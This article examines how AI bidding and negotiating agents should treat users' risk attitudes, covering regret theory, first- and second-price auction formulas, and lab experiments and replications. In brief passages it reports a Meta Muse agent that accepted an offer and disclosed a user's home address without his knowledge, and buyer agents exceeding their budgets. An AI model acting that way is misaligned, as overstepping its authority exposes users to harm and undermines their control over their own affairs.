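# How AI agents that bid and negotiate for users should handle the user's biased risk preferences

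## The choice an agent faces when its user misjudges risk

Bidding and negotiating agents are programs that make offers for a person or a firm. They bid in auctions, haggle over second-hand goods and settle terms with suppliers. Anyone who makes such offers has to weigh a better price against a lower chance of a deal. The balance they choose depends on their risk attitude, which is how much expected gain they give up to avoid uncertainty or to take it on. An agent may have to act for someone who has thought through their risk attitude or for someone who has simply got the odds wrong.

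A café owner wants a used coffee grinder that is worth $400 to her. The seller takes sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Her one rival is equally likely to bid any amount between $0 and $400. She hates missing out, and she tells her agent to "make sure we get it". Taken literally, that means bidding $400, which always wins but never earns her anything. Left to herself, she would bid $300, which wins three times in four and leaves her $100 better off when it wins, an average profit of $75. A bid of $200 wins half the time and leaves her $200 better off when it wins, an average profit of $100, which is the highest of any bid. If the agent can work this out from records of past auctions, it can bid $300, as she would have, or bid less.

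She is the agent's principal, or user. The agent's provider, the company that built it, may have its own interests, such as a commission that grows with the price.

### Expected value, expected utility and risk aversion

The $75 and the $100 are expected values: multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50. Many people would still rather have $40 for certain. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, explains this by giving each sum of money a utility, a number for how much the person values it. The person then picks the option with the highest average utility, which need not be the one with the highest average payout:

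expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Here each x is a possible outcome, p is its probability and u(x) is its utility. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money. Winning $100 is worth 10, winning nothing is worth 0, and the coin toss is worth 5. A certain $25 is also worth 5, so this person would accept $25 instead of the toss, giving up $25 of expected gain to avoid the uncertainty. They are risk-averse because their utility curve flattens, with each further dollar adding less utility than the one before. Someone whose curve is a straight line is risk-neutral, and someone whose curve steepens is risk-seeking. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of papers from Rethink Priorities on what attitude to risk an AI agent should have, describes a risk-averse agent as one that prefers a high chance of a decent outcome to a lower chance of a better one.

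In the grinder auction $200 is the risk-neutral bid, the one that maximises expected profit and ignores how the profit varies.

### Where a risk attitude comes from

The café owner's $300 could have at least three explanations, and they call for different things from her agent.

She may simply like certainty. If her utility is the square root of her profit, a bid of $300 has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10, or 7.5, and a bid of $200 has one of 0.5 × 14.1, or about 7.1. In that case, she prefers the higher bid even though she knows the odds and knows that it lowers her average profit.

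She may be trying to avoid regret. In 1982 David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in *Regret Theory*, separately proposed that people look ahead to how an outcome will compare with what they would have had if they had chosen otherwise. Loomes and Sugden's version compares two actions, A and B, across all the ways things might turn out. If the actions would bring utilities a₁ and b₁ in one case, a₂ and b₂ in another, and so on, the person prefers A when

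p₁ × Q(a₁ − b₁) + p₂ × Q(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0

The function Q converts each gap into how much it matters to the person, including any regret or rejoicing. If Q is a straight line, the rule gives the same answers as expected utility. Loomes and Sugden assumed that Q grows faster than the gap, so one large regret outweighs several small ones that add up to the same amount. This assumption let them explain why some people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They did not regard such people as irrational, and Bell thought that including regret might make expected utility better at both guiding and predicting decisions.

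For the grinder, though, the rule favours the lower bid. Compared with $200, a bid of $300 leaves the café owner $100 better off if the rival bids between $200 and $300, which happens one time in four. It leaves her $100 worse off if the rival bids under $200, which happens one time in two. If she counts every dollar alike, these differences are equal in size, so $200 is the better bid whatever the shape of Q. Regret raises her bid only if missing out hurts more than overpaying. Auction researchers therefore distinguish loser regret, felt when a higher but still profitable bid would have won, from winner regret, felt when a lower bid would have been enough. If the auctioneer announces only the winning bid, the loser can see whether she missed a profit, but the winner has little to regret because she doesn't learn how much she overpaid. Suppose the café owner feels only loser regret, and minds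 each dollar of missed profit as much as a dollar lost. With a bid of $200 she misses $50 of profit on average, and subtracting that from her average profit of $100 leaves $50. With a bid of $300 she misses only $12.50, and subtracting that from her average profit of $75 leaves $62.50, so she prefers to bid $300.

Or she may be wrong about the odds. If she believes that nobody bids under $200 for a grinder like this one, she expects the rival's bid to fall between $200 and $400. A bid of $200 then looks hopeless, while $300 seems to offer an even chance of a $100 profit, and by her estimate no other bid has a higher expected profit. This buyer doesn't dislike risk, but her risk attitude is miscalibrated because it rests on wrong probabilities. A risk attitude is also miscalibrated if it fits small stakes but would be absurd for large ones.

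The same three explanations apply in a procurement tender, where suppliers compete for a firm's order and the lowest price wins. Suppose a machine shop quotes $84,000 for a job that costs it $80,000, although a quote of $90,000 would earn more on average. The owner may like a full order book enough to accept a thin margin. The owner may still be thinking about the last tender, which the shop lost by a few hundred dollars. Or the owner may expect six competitors when there are usually two.

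The risk in a negotiation is that the other side walks away. Suppose a buyer offers $9,000 for a used car, and the seller can always sell it to a dealer for $8,000 instead. If the seller asks for $9,600, the buyer leaves one time in ten and otherwise agrees, so asking brings in $9,440 on average. The seller may still take the $9,000 because they prefer a sure thing, because they still think about a buyer who got away last spring, or because they believe that half of all buyers leave when they hear a counteroffer. If that belief were true, asking for more would bring in $8,800 on average, and taking the $9,000 would be right even for someone indifferent to risk. A seller who is sure that every buyer will come back makes the opposite mistake and holds out for too long.

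### Three auction formats

How much a user's attitude to risk costs them depends on the rules of the sale. The grinder was sold in a first-price auction, where bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each extra dollar bid raises the chance of winning but reduces the profit from winning by a dollar.

In a second-price auction, bids are also sealed and the highest bidder also wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the grinder were sold this way, "make sure we get it" would be sound advice. With a bid of $400, the café owner always wins, pays the rival's bid, and makes an average profit of $200. A bid of $300 reduces the average to $187.50 because it loses some auctions that would have been profitable to win. The automatic bidding on eBay comes close to this format. eBay's *Automatic bidding* explains that the user enters the most they would pay, and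 the software raises their bid in small steps, only as far as needed to stay in the lead. Between $250 and $499.99 the step is $5, so a user with a limit of $400 whose strongest rival stops at $310 pays about $315.

In a reverse auction, suppliers compete to sell to a buyer and the lowest price wins, so a supplier who fears losing bids lower. Large firms use these auctions heavily. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, the shipping company Maersk had run more than 10,000 electronic auctions by June 2023, and Walmart applied them to 65% of its indirect spending in 2022.

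### Where agents already bid and negotiate

Software has set bids in online advertising for years. In spring 2021, more than 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding, according to the company's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*. Google's *About Smart Bidding* says the current service sets a separate bid in every auction to pursue a goal the advertiser picks, such as getting as many sales or sign-ups as the budget allows or reaching a target return on spending. These goals are totals and averages, so they don't account for how much the advertiser minds a bad week. Google also sells the advertising space its software bids for, so the company has an interest in the price.

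Agents for ordinary shoppers are newer. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026, and promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that it can negotiate for its user, such as getting more for a car or lowering a bill, and that it checks with the user before a purchase. Sataua reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026) that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, and that within a day it had accepted an offer, given out his home address and agreed to a pickup without his knowledge. OpenAI and other companies are also rolling out shopping agents, though some retailers, including Amazon, block them (Marketplace, *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping*, 2026).

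eBay keeps its own automatic bidding but, as TechSpot reported, has barred outside agents without prior permission since February 20, 2026. The new terms, which PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes, extend to any process that tries to place orders "without human review". Amazon went to court over the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity and won an order against it, which an appeals court threw out in August 2026; the case continues. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, draws attention to what shoppers lose sight of in the meantime. Someone who sends an agent gets back a short list and never sees the products it dropped. A user in that position would also find it hard to tell whether the agent had followed their attitude to risk or replaced it.

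Companies have gone further than consumers in letting agents close deals alone. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* gives the example of Walmart, whose software agrees restocking terms with suppliers of cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. Pactum, which sells negotiating agents, says its customers include more than 50 large firms with combined spending of $55 billion, and reports over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell. Those are the vendor's own figures, but the trade press describes the same trend. By July 2026, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) was treating how much authority to give the software as the open issue.

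Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the closest look at agents trading for real people. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and their preferred bargaining style. An agent for each employee then traded with the other agents. Once bidding had begun, the agents did not consult anyone, which Anthropic does not recommend for real use. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

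Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging anything. In two of the four runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, the strong model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees did not notice the difference, and rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

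One employee wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler", while another told the agent to negotiate hard and open with low offers. Sellers who asked for an aggressive style got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the aggressive style had no statistically significant effect. A user's attitude therefore seems to have affected the deal mainly through the price they named. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods with colleagues, and larger stakes or tougher opponents could change the result.

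A higher spending limit can also make an agent bargain less hard. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine language models bargained with one another over cars, electronics and real estate, with buyer budgets ranging from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. Every buyer agent was told to get the lowest price it could, but those with the highest budgets gave in sooner and won smaller discounts on the same products. Some agents also went over budget. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a café owner who raises her limit just to be safe could pay more with an agent like these, because it may bargain less hard without anyone having chosen that.

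### Carrying out and correcting

An agent that does what its builder intended can either carry out the user's risk attitude, acting on it as it stands, or correct it, acting on a different attitude judged better for the user. Rethink Priorities draws a distinction that bears on this choice, between modelling the agent as a proxy for its user and modelling it as an off-the-shelf tool.

Carrying out the café owner's preference means bidding $300, whatever her reasons. The effect of correcting it depends on why she would have bid that much. If she has the odds wrong, the agent can use the right odds, keep everything else about her the same, and bid $200, as she would have done herself with better information. If she likes certainty, she has made no factual error, and bidding $200 replaces her attitude to risk with a different one. If she dreads the regret of losing, someone has to decide whether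 that regret, which she really will feel, counts as a harm to her like any other.

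## How risk aversion and regret change a bid

So far the café owner's agent has compared only two bids, $200 and $300. To act on her attitude to risk, it has to find the best of all possible bids, both for the grinder and for whatever she wants next. *Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, 2008) gives a bidding formula for someone who wants profit but also feels regret. A risk-averse bidder who feels no regret follows the same formula, so the agent cannot tell from the owner's bids alone whether she is risk-averse or feels regret.

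### The best bid for someone who feels regret

The formula applies to a first-price auction with N bidders. A bidder knows what the item is worth to her, v, and chooses her bid, b. Her N − 1 rivals bid independently, and each is equally likely to bid any amount from zero to a maximum, A.

If she wins, her profit is v − b. Each dollar she overpays feels like losing another α dollars, where α is the weight of her winner regret. Each dollar of profit she misses feels like losing β dollars, where β is the weight of her loser regret. Before the auction, then,

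expected utility = (v − b) × F(b) − α × average overpayment − β × average missed profit

where F(b) is the chance that a bid of b wins.

Suppose she raises her bid by one cent. In the auctions she would have won anyway, she now pays a cent more and overpays by a cent more, which costs her 1 + α cents each time. In return, she wins a few auctions that she would have narrowly lost. Each of these brings her a profit of v − b and spares her the regret of missing it, which together are worth (1 + β) × (v − b). Let f(b) be the rate at which her chance of winning rises with her bid. At the best bid, the gain from one more cent equals the cost:

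(1 + β) × (v − b) × f(b) = (1 + α) × F(b)

Dividing both sides by 1 + β, and writing ρ for (1 + α)/(1 + β), gives

(v − b) × f(b) = ρ × F(b)

The two regrets therefore affect the bid only through the number ρ. Someone who feels both equally has a ρ of 1 and bids like someone who feels neither. A ρ below 1 means loser regret weighs more.

The last step uses the assumption about the rivals. One rival bids less than b with probability b/A, and all of them do with probability (b/A)^(N − 1). If she raises her bid by 1%, this probability rises by about N − 1 percent, which means that f(b) = F(b) × (N − 1)/b. Putting this into the equation cancels F(b) and leaves (v − b) × (N − 1) = ρ × b, so the best bid is

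b = v × (N − 1) / ((N − 1) + ρ)

If this comes to more than A, she should bid A, which already wins every time.

For the grinder, v is $400 and there is one rival, so the best bid is $400/(1 + ρ), which is $200 without regret. If the café owner minds missing a dollar of profit as much as losing a dollar, β is 1, ρ is ½ and her best bid is about $267, which suits her better than $200 or $300.

The rivals' maximum bid, A, does not appear in the formula. If the rivals all raise their bids by a fifth, she wins less often, but her best bid stays the same as long as it is still below their maximum. An agent that uses the formula needs to know how many rivals there are and that their bids are spread evenly upwards from zero, but it doesn't need to know their maximum bid.

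### A worked example

A buyer values an item at 60 and has two rivals, each equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 66.67. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok used these rivals in their laboratory, where each computerised bidder had a value of up to 100 and bid two-thirds of that value.

If the buyer feels no regret, her best bid is 60 × 2/3, or 40. Each rival bids less than 40 with probability 0.6, so she wins with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. She makes a profit of 20 if she wins, so her expected profit is 7.20.

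Now suppose she feels no winner regret and β is 0.64, about what Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok estimated for bidders who saw, after each loss, how much profit they had missed. Then ρ is 1/1.64, or 0.61, and her best bid is 120/2.61, or about 46.

| | Bid of 40 | Bid of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 36% | 48% |
| Profit from winning | 20.00 | 14.04 |
| Expected profit | 7.20 | 6.67 |
| Standard deviation of profit | 9.60 | 7.01 |
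| Average missed profit | 4.20 | 2.25 |

(The right-hand column uses the unrounded bid, 45.96.)

The higher bid costs her 0.53 in expected profit, or about 7%. It also reduces the standard deviation of her profit, which measures how far results spread around the average, by 27%, and cuts the profit she can expect to miss by almost half. If the agent corrected her bid to 40, she would earn 0.53 more per auction on average but have more of the regret she wanted to avoid.

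The cost is small because expected profit changes slowly near its peak. It falls fast at higher bids, and a bid of 55 would earn only 3.40 on average. The same loser regret raises her best bid from 30 to 37 against one rival, but only from 54 to 56 against nine, because so many rivals already leave her little room to bid below her value.

### Why risk-averse bidders follow the same formula

Take a bidder who feels no regret and whose utility from a profit is that profit raised to a power r between 0 and 1. A power of ½ is the square root from the café owner's example. Economists call this attitude constant relative risk aversion, because multiplying all the sums at stake by the same number does not change which option the person prefers. Her expected utility is (v − b)^r × F(b). A slightly higher bid wins more often but reduces the utility of each win, and at the best bid these effects balance:

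(v − b)^r × f(b) = r × (v − b)^(r − 1) × F(b)

Dividing both sides by (v − b)^(r − 1) gives

(v − b) × f(b) = r × F(b)

This is the regretful bidder's equation with r in place of ρ. A buyer with no regret and an r of 0.61 would also bid 46 in the worked example. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, prove that two equally risk-averse bidders each bid v/(1 + r).

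*On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) explains why risk aversion raises bids. It calls one bid safer than another if someone who prefers it would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. A bidder who values an item at 60 might bid 40 or 46. If the highest rival bid is below 40, either bid wins, but bidding 46 earns her 14 instead of 20. If the highest rival bid is between 40 and 46, only the bid of 46 wins, and she earns 14 instead of nothing. The higher bid reduces the best outcome and improves the worst, so it works like insurance against losing. The argument assumes that winning never leaves the bidder worse off than losing, which is true if she knows what the item is worth and bids less than that.

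Risk aversion and regret can lead to the same bid however the rivals bid, because neither balancing equation assumes a particular pattern of rival bids. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2006), in *Regret in auctions*, point out that any bid a bidder with constant relative risk aversion would make could also come from a risk-neutral bidder with the right mix of regrets. Collecting more first-price bids doesn't help tell the two apart, because both bidders always choose the same bid when they have the same value and face the same rivals.

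At least four explanations fit the café owner's $300 bid exactly. She may value a profit at its cube root, which makes r one-third. She may mind a missed dollar twice as much as a lost one, which makes ρ one-third. She may be indifferent to risk and believe that her rival never bids under $200. Or she may be indifferent to risk, right about the odds, and hoping to get $600 worth of use out of the grinder. Economists are familiar with this last problem. Pease and Whitmeyer note that bids alone typically do not separate what people think an item is worth from how they feel about risk.

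Some kinds of regret affect bids differently from risk aversion. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok also allow for a fixed amount of regret at losing an auction the bidder could have won at a profit, however small. If this feels to the café owner like losing $50, she bids as if the grinder were worth $450, which means $225 instead of $200. She would also add $25 when bidding against one rival for a $4,000 espresso machine, whereas a risk-averse bidder would add ten times as much as for the grinder. An agent with records of both purchases could tell the difference. It could also check whether her bids change when the auctioneer reveals more about the other bids afterwards, which experimenters have used to test for regret.

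An agent that follows the user's risk preferences in a first-price auction doesn't need to know whether risk aversion or regret motivates the user, because the same value of ρ gives the right bid in either case. It does need to know if it intends to correct those preferences.

### When the rivals are cautious too

In the worked example, the buyer's loser regret raises her chance of winning because her rivals don't share it. If all three bidders have the same regret and follow the formula, everyone bids about 77% of their value instead of 67%, and the bidder with the highest value still wins. A buyer with a value of 60 still wins 36% of the time, but she earns 14.04 from each win, and her expected profit falls from 7.20 to 5.05. The seller receives the extra money. A provider whose agents all bid cautiously for competing users could produce this result even if no user would object to their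 own agent's bid.

Bichler and colleagues studied what happens when only one of two bidders is risk-averse and each knows the other's attitude. With values from 0 to 100 and an r of 0.8, the risk-averse bidder earned 16.0 on average and the risk-neutral one 15.4. If both had been risk-neutral, they would have earned about 16.6 each. The risk-averse bidder therefore earned more than its opponent but less than it would have if it had been risk-neutral too.

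They then let two profit-seeking firms choose the risk setting of their bidding agents, as competitors might in a market where they meet thousands of times. Setting r above 1 makes an agent risk-seeking, so it bids low and waits for larger profits. When both agents started out risk-neutral, a firm that raised its own agent's r to 1.25 increased its average profit from 16.7 to 17.1. If both firms did so, each earned 18.5. Profits rose because the other agent adapted by bidding lower too. Without that adaptation the change wouldn't help, since the risk-neutral bid by definition earns the most against a rival whose bids stay the same. In an all-pay auction, by contrast, where losers also pay their bids, the firms did best to choose the most risk-averse agents available. A firm's best setting for its agent may therefore differ from its own attitude to risk without anyone having made a mistake.

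### Suppliers in a reverse auction

The formula also gives a supplier's best price in a reverse auction. Measure costs and prices as fractions of the highest cost any supplier could have. A supplier with cost c who asks for a price p is then in the same position as a buyer with value 1 − c who bids 1 − p, since both earn p − c from winning. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best price is

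p = c + (1 − c) × ρ / ((N − 1) + ρ)

When three suppliers compete, one with a cost of 0.4 and no regret bids 0.4 + 0.6/3, or 0.60. With the loser regret from the worked example, it bids 0.54. If the highest possible cost is $100,000, the supplier with regret quotes $54,000 instead of $60,000 for a job that costs $40,000. Against two rivals who price without regret, the lower quote raises its chance of winning from 36% to 48% but reduces its expected profit from $7,200 to about $6,670.

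In *Reverse auctions with regret-anticipated bidders*, Qian, Fang and colleagues (2018) worked out suppliers' prices without requiring their costs to be evenly spread, but assuming that all suppliers feel regret to the same degree. Loser regret lowers every supplier's price and winner regret raises it. The buyer therefore pays less in a first-price reverse auction than in a second-price one if loser regret is stronger, and more if winner regret is stronger. Without regret, or with equal amounts of both, the two formats cost the buyer the same on average. Where winner regret pushes prices up, Qian, Fang and colleagues suggest that the buyer set a reserve price, the most it is willing to pay. As the number of suppliers grows, the best reserve price rises if loser regret is stronger and falls if winner regret is stronger.

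These results are for imagined suppliers, and real ones may not feel what buyers feel. In second-price sales auctions, people tend to bid more than the item is worth to them, and researchers often attribute this to the joy of winning or to spite. The same motives should lead suppliers to ask for less than their cost. Ehrhart and Ott (2019) found the opposite in *How the Auction Design Influences Procurement Prices*. In their second-price procurement auctions with known costs, 21 of 36 bids were above cost and only 2 were below what theory predicts. They suggest that selling makes people aim for a profit, even though a higher bid in this format cannot raise the price they receive when they win. The participants were students who each took part in a single auction, and the format was not first-price, so the experiment doesn't show how much loser regret a machine shop feels. But it is a reason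 not to build the 0.64 from an experiment with buyers into a supplier's agent.

### When the attitude to risk should not matter

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the highest rival bid. Suppose a buyer knows that an item is worth 60 to her. If she bids 70 instead of 60, she wins additional auctions only when the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and she loses money on each. If she bids 50, she misses auctions in which the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, and she would have made a profit on each. Bidding 60 is at least as good as any other bid whatever her rivals do, so her best bid doesn't depend on her attitude to risk.

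Regret doesn't change this, because with a bid of 60 she never loses an auction she could have won at a profit and never pays more than she had to to win. Qian and colleagues prove the equivalent for a regretful supplier, whose best bid in a second-price reverse auction is its own cost.

An agent that bids below her value out of habit costs her money here. Suppose her two rivals have values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and bid them truthfully. Bidding her full value of 60 earns her 7.20 on average, the same as the risk-neutral bid of 40 earned in the first-price auction. In this auction, bidding 40 earns only 5.33, and the more cautious first-price bid of 46 earns 6.21.

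Risk aversion does affect the café owner's bid in a second-price auction if she is unsure what the item is worth. Say a second grinder is worth $500 if its motor is sound and $300 if it isn't, with equal chances. Someone indifferent to risk should bid $400. If the most she would pay for such a gamble is $380, she should bid $380. Pease and Whitmeyer show that, as long as the bidder knows what she gets if she loses, more risk aversion lowers her second-price bid, because winning is now the risky outcome. Her caution therefore lowers her bid here, although it raised her bid above $200 in the first-price auction. Much of what people buy second-hand is of uncertain quality, and eBay's automatic bidding comes close to a second-price auction. An agent using it may therefore have good reason to lower a cautious user's limit and none to raise it.

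Language models have confused second-price auctions with first-price ones. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four models bid in second-price auctions for items worth up to $49, and told each model exactly what the item was worth to it. On average, the models bid $2.67 below that value. In their written plans they often reasoned as if they would have to pay their own bid, and GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about as often in second-price auctions as in first-price ones. Risk aversion does not change the best bid in a second-price auction, but when the researchers told the models to be risk-averse, and to pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, the average gap grew to $4.71.

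These were older models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also tested more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which already bid close to their values. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory prescribes. People tend to bid above their value in this format, so a user may find such an agent's correct bids too low.

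For weaker models, a better explanation of the rules helps. Zhu and colleagues reduced the average gap between bid and value, in either direction, from $3.20 to $1.95 by stating that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, not the price. Explaining what happens in each case reduced it to $1.29. A builder should also have the agent check the auction format before it uses the user's attitude to risk, because in a second-price auction for an item of known value, the agent can ignore that attitude and bid the value.

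## What experiments show about regret in bidding

Bids alone don't show whether a bidder dislikes risk or fears regret, so experimenters vary what bidders find out after the auction. With loser feedback, losers learn the winning bid and can see how much profit they missed. With winner feedback, winners learn the second-highest bid and can see how much they overpaid. Neither changes the odds or the payoffs, so someone who cares only about money should bid the same either way, however much they dislike risk. Someone who fears regret should bid more when expecting loser feedback and less when expecting winner feedback. An agent that attributes a high bid to regret is relying on these experiments, whose results conflict.

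### Bidding once

In *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, Filiz and Ozbay (2006) put 96 New York University students into groups of four for a single first-price auction, so that no earlier loss could affect their bids. Each student got a list of ten possible values between 0 and 100 and wrote a bid next to each, knowing that one line would be picked at random to count. Before bidding, 36 students read that they would get loser feedback, 32 that they would get winner feedback, and 28 that they would learn only whether they had won.

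Four risk-neutral bidders who expect each other to be risk-neutral would each bid 75% of their value. The students who expected loser feedback bid 87%, those who expected no feedback bid 79%, and those who expected winner feedback bid 77%. Only the loser-feedback group differed significantly from the others. Under the formula for regretful bidders, a bid of 87% implies that missing a dollar of profit feels like losing $1.23, about twice the $0.64 used in the worked example.

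After bidding, but before they knew the result, the students rated the emotions they expected to feel on a scale from 1 to 9. Expected regret averaged 6.19 for losing and then seeing the winning bid, but only 2.69 for winning and then seeing the second-highest bid. Filiz and Ozbay concluded that people foresee loser regret but not winner regret. Expected regret was only weakly correlated with bids, though. Among the students who expected loser feedback, the correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 when the ratings were split into above and below average.

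### A hundred decisions against two computers

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok gave people much more practice. Each of 80 students at Penn State made 100 bidding decisions against two computerised rivals, and the software used every bid in ten separate auctions. Before confirming a bid, the students saw its chance of winning and its expected profit, so misjudged odds are unlikely to explain their high bids. Another 49 students, who did not see the chance of winning, bid about the same.

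The risk-neutral bid was 66.7% of value. Students with loser feedback alone bid 76.6% of value on average, those with both kinds 72.6%, those with neither 71.5%, and those with winner feedback alone 69.7%. Adding winner feedback to loser feedback lowered bids by 4 percentage points. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if feedback had no effect, was 0.01. Loser feedback alone raised bids by 5 points compared with no feedback (p = 0.005). The other two comparisons also went in the predicted direction, but over all the rounds they were not significant at the usual 5% level.

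Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok suggested that governments may lose revenue by publishing losing bids. The US government does this in some sales, including those of offshore mineral rights, so a winning company can see how much it overpaid. In the experiment, disclosing losing bids lowered prices by 3 to 5%, and a similar drop across federal auctions would cost the government a lot of money. But the students knew exactly what each item was worth to them, whereas an oil company has to guess what is under the seabed, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much such a company would change its bid.

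A second paper by Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, *A Direct Test of Risk Aversion and Regret* (2009), compared regret and risk aversion as explanations for high bids. For each bid, some participants earned the result of one auction and others earned the average result of ten, which is much less risky. If risk aversion explained the high bids, participants who received the average should have bid less. With loser feedback, the risk-aversion model predicted that bids would fall from 75.8% of value to 72.3%, but the actual figure was 76.6%. Bids did not fall significantly under any of the four kinds of feedback.

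This is evidence against risk aversion as the cause of high bids in the laboratory, but we can infer little from it about bids on a $4,000 espresso machine. The participants earned about 11 cents per decision, and their pay added up over 100 decisions, so they faced little risk.

The results for regret depended on how many auction results people saw for each bid. When each bid counted in one auction and the software showed only that result, people bid 76.0% of value with loser feedback and 76.4% without any feedback. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok suggest that people without feedback bid high to win and learn how their rivals were bidding, since they couldn't see the winning bid when they lost. That could have hidden an effect of regret. Still, most real auctions also give only one result per bid.

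Where feedback had an effect, the effect generally lasted through all 100 decisions, even though high bids cost people money. People who saw one result per bid earned $10.76 on average, but would have earned $13.67 with risk-neutral bids.

### Four attempts to repeat the result

*A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023) repeated ten prominent experiments, including the 2008 one. Long and Tong report in *Replication Report for “Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions”* that they and a team at another university compared loser feedback alone with both kinds of feedback. They calculated that 64 people would give each attempt a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The teams discarded an initial online round with 138 participants because the software had displayed the wrong second-highest bid. Both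 teams then ran the experiment online because of the pandemic, and later in person because the online results were not significant.

| Experiment | People | Bid with loser feedback only (% of value) | Bid with both kinds (% of value) | Gap (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Penn State | 40 | 76.60 | 72.63 | 3.97 | 0.010 |
| Wisconsin, online | 69 | 74.18 | 72.67 | 1.51 | 0.216 |
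| Cornell, online | 66 | 74.82 | 72.51 | 2.31 | 0.115 |
| Wisconsin, in person | 67 | 74.35 | 72.60 | 1.75 | 0.120 |
| Cornell, in person | 66 | 74.58 | 71.24 | 3.34 | 0.045 |

All four gaps are in the predicted direction but smaller than the original, and only one is significant at the 5% level. The editor of *Management Science* reported in the journal in 2023 that six of the ten experiments replicated at both sites, two at one site and two at neither. By Long and Tong's figures, this experiment replicated only at Cornell.

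Counting how many of the four attempts found a significant result makes the evidence look weaker than it is. Pooling them, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a gap of 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.9. Winner feedback probably lowers bids in repeated play, but by about half as much as the original experiment suggested. The difference is about $9 for an item worth $400.

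However, both groups in these attempts had loser feedback, and only the winner feedback varied. The comparison therefore tests whether people bid less when they can see that they overpaid. It does not test whether the fear of missing out, the kind of regret that might explain the café owner's $300, makes them bid more.

Loser feedback can also raise bids for a reason unrelated to regret. *How to Boost Revenues in First-Price Auctions?*, a seminar summary from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes an experiment in which bids rose in the long run when the auctioneer disclosed only past winning bids instead of all past bids. The proposed explanation is that some bidders treat winning bids as typical and so overestimate the competition. A user who makes this mistake needs better information about the odds. This mistake is less likely to explain the Penn State results, because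 most of those students saw their true chance of winning before they confirmed each bid.

### One-shot auctions again

Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2015), in *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, noticed a conflict in earlier work. In repeated auctions, feedback generally changed bids in later rounds, but most studies found no effect in the first round. If people react to regret only after experiencing it, Filiz and Ozbay's students should not have reacted at all.

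Katuščák and colleagues ran one-shot auctions with 624 students in Prague. They used four versions, one of which exactly copied Filiz and Ozbay's procedure. The table gives average bids as a percentage of value and counts only the people in the two groups it compares. The last row is Katuščák and colleagues' recalculation from Filiz and Ozbay's data.

| Version | People | Risk-neutral bid | No feedback | Loser feedback |
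|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computer rival | 144 | 50 | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| One human rival | 144 | 50 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| Three human rivals | 96 | 75 | 75.6 | 78.5 |
| Copy of Filiz and Ozbay | 96 | 75 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| Filiz and Ozbay's original | 64 | 75 | 79.0 | 88.3 |

None of the differences in Prague was significant, and two were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Winner feedback, tested in the first two versions, also made no significant difference to average bids. If loser feedback had as large an effect in Prague as in New York, each version with four bidders would have had a 73% to 96% chance of detecting it, depending on the version and the method of calculation.

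It is not clear why the New York result was so different. The economists John Kagel and Dan Levin had questioned its statistical significance, but the gap remained significant (p = 0.003) when Katuščák and colleagues allowed for each student having made ten bids. The stakes in Prague were higher, at about $1.30 per point instead of $0.50 in the auctions with four bidders. Most of the Prague students were studying economics or business, but those who weren't showed no consistent effect of feedback, and neither did the 333 participants who had bid in auctions outside the laboratory. The New York gap may have been due to chance, or it may reflect an unmeasured difference between the two groups of students.

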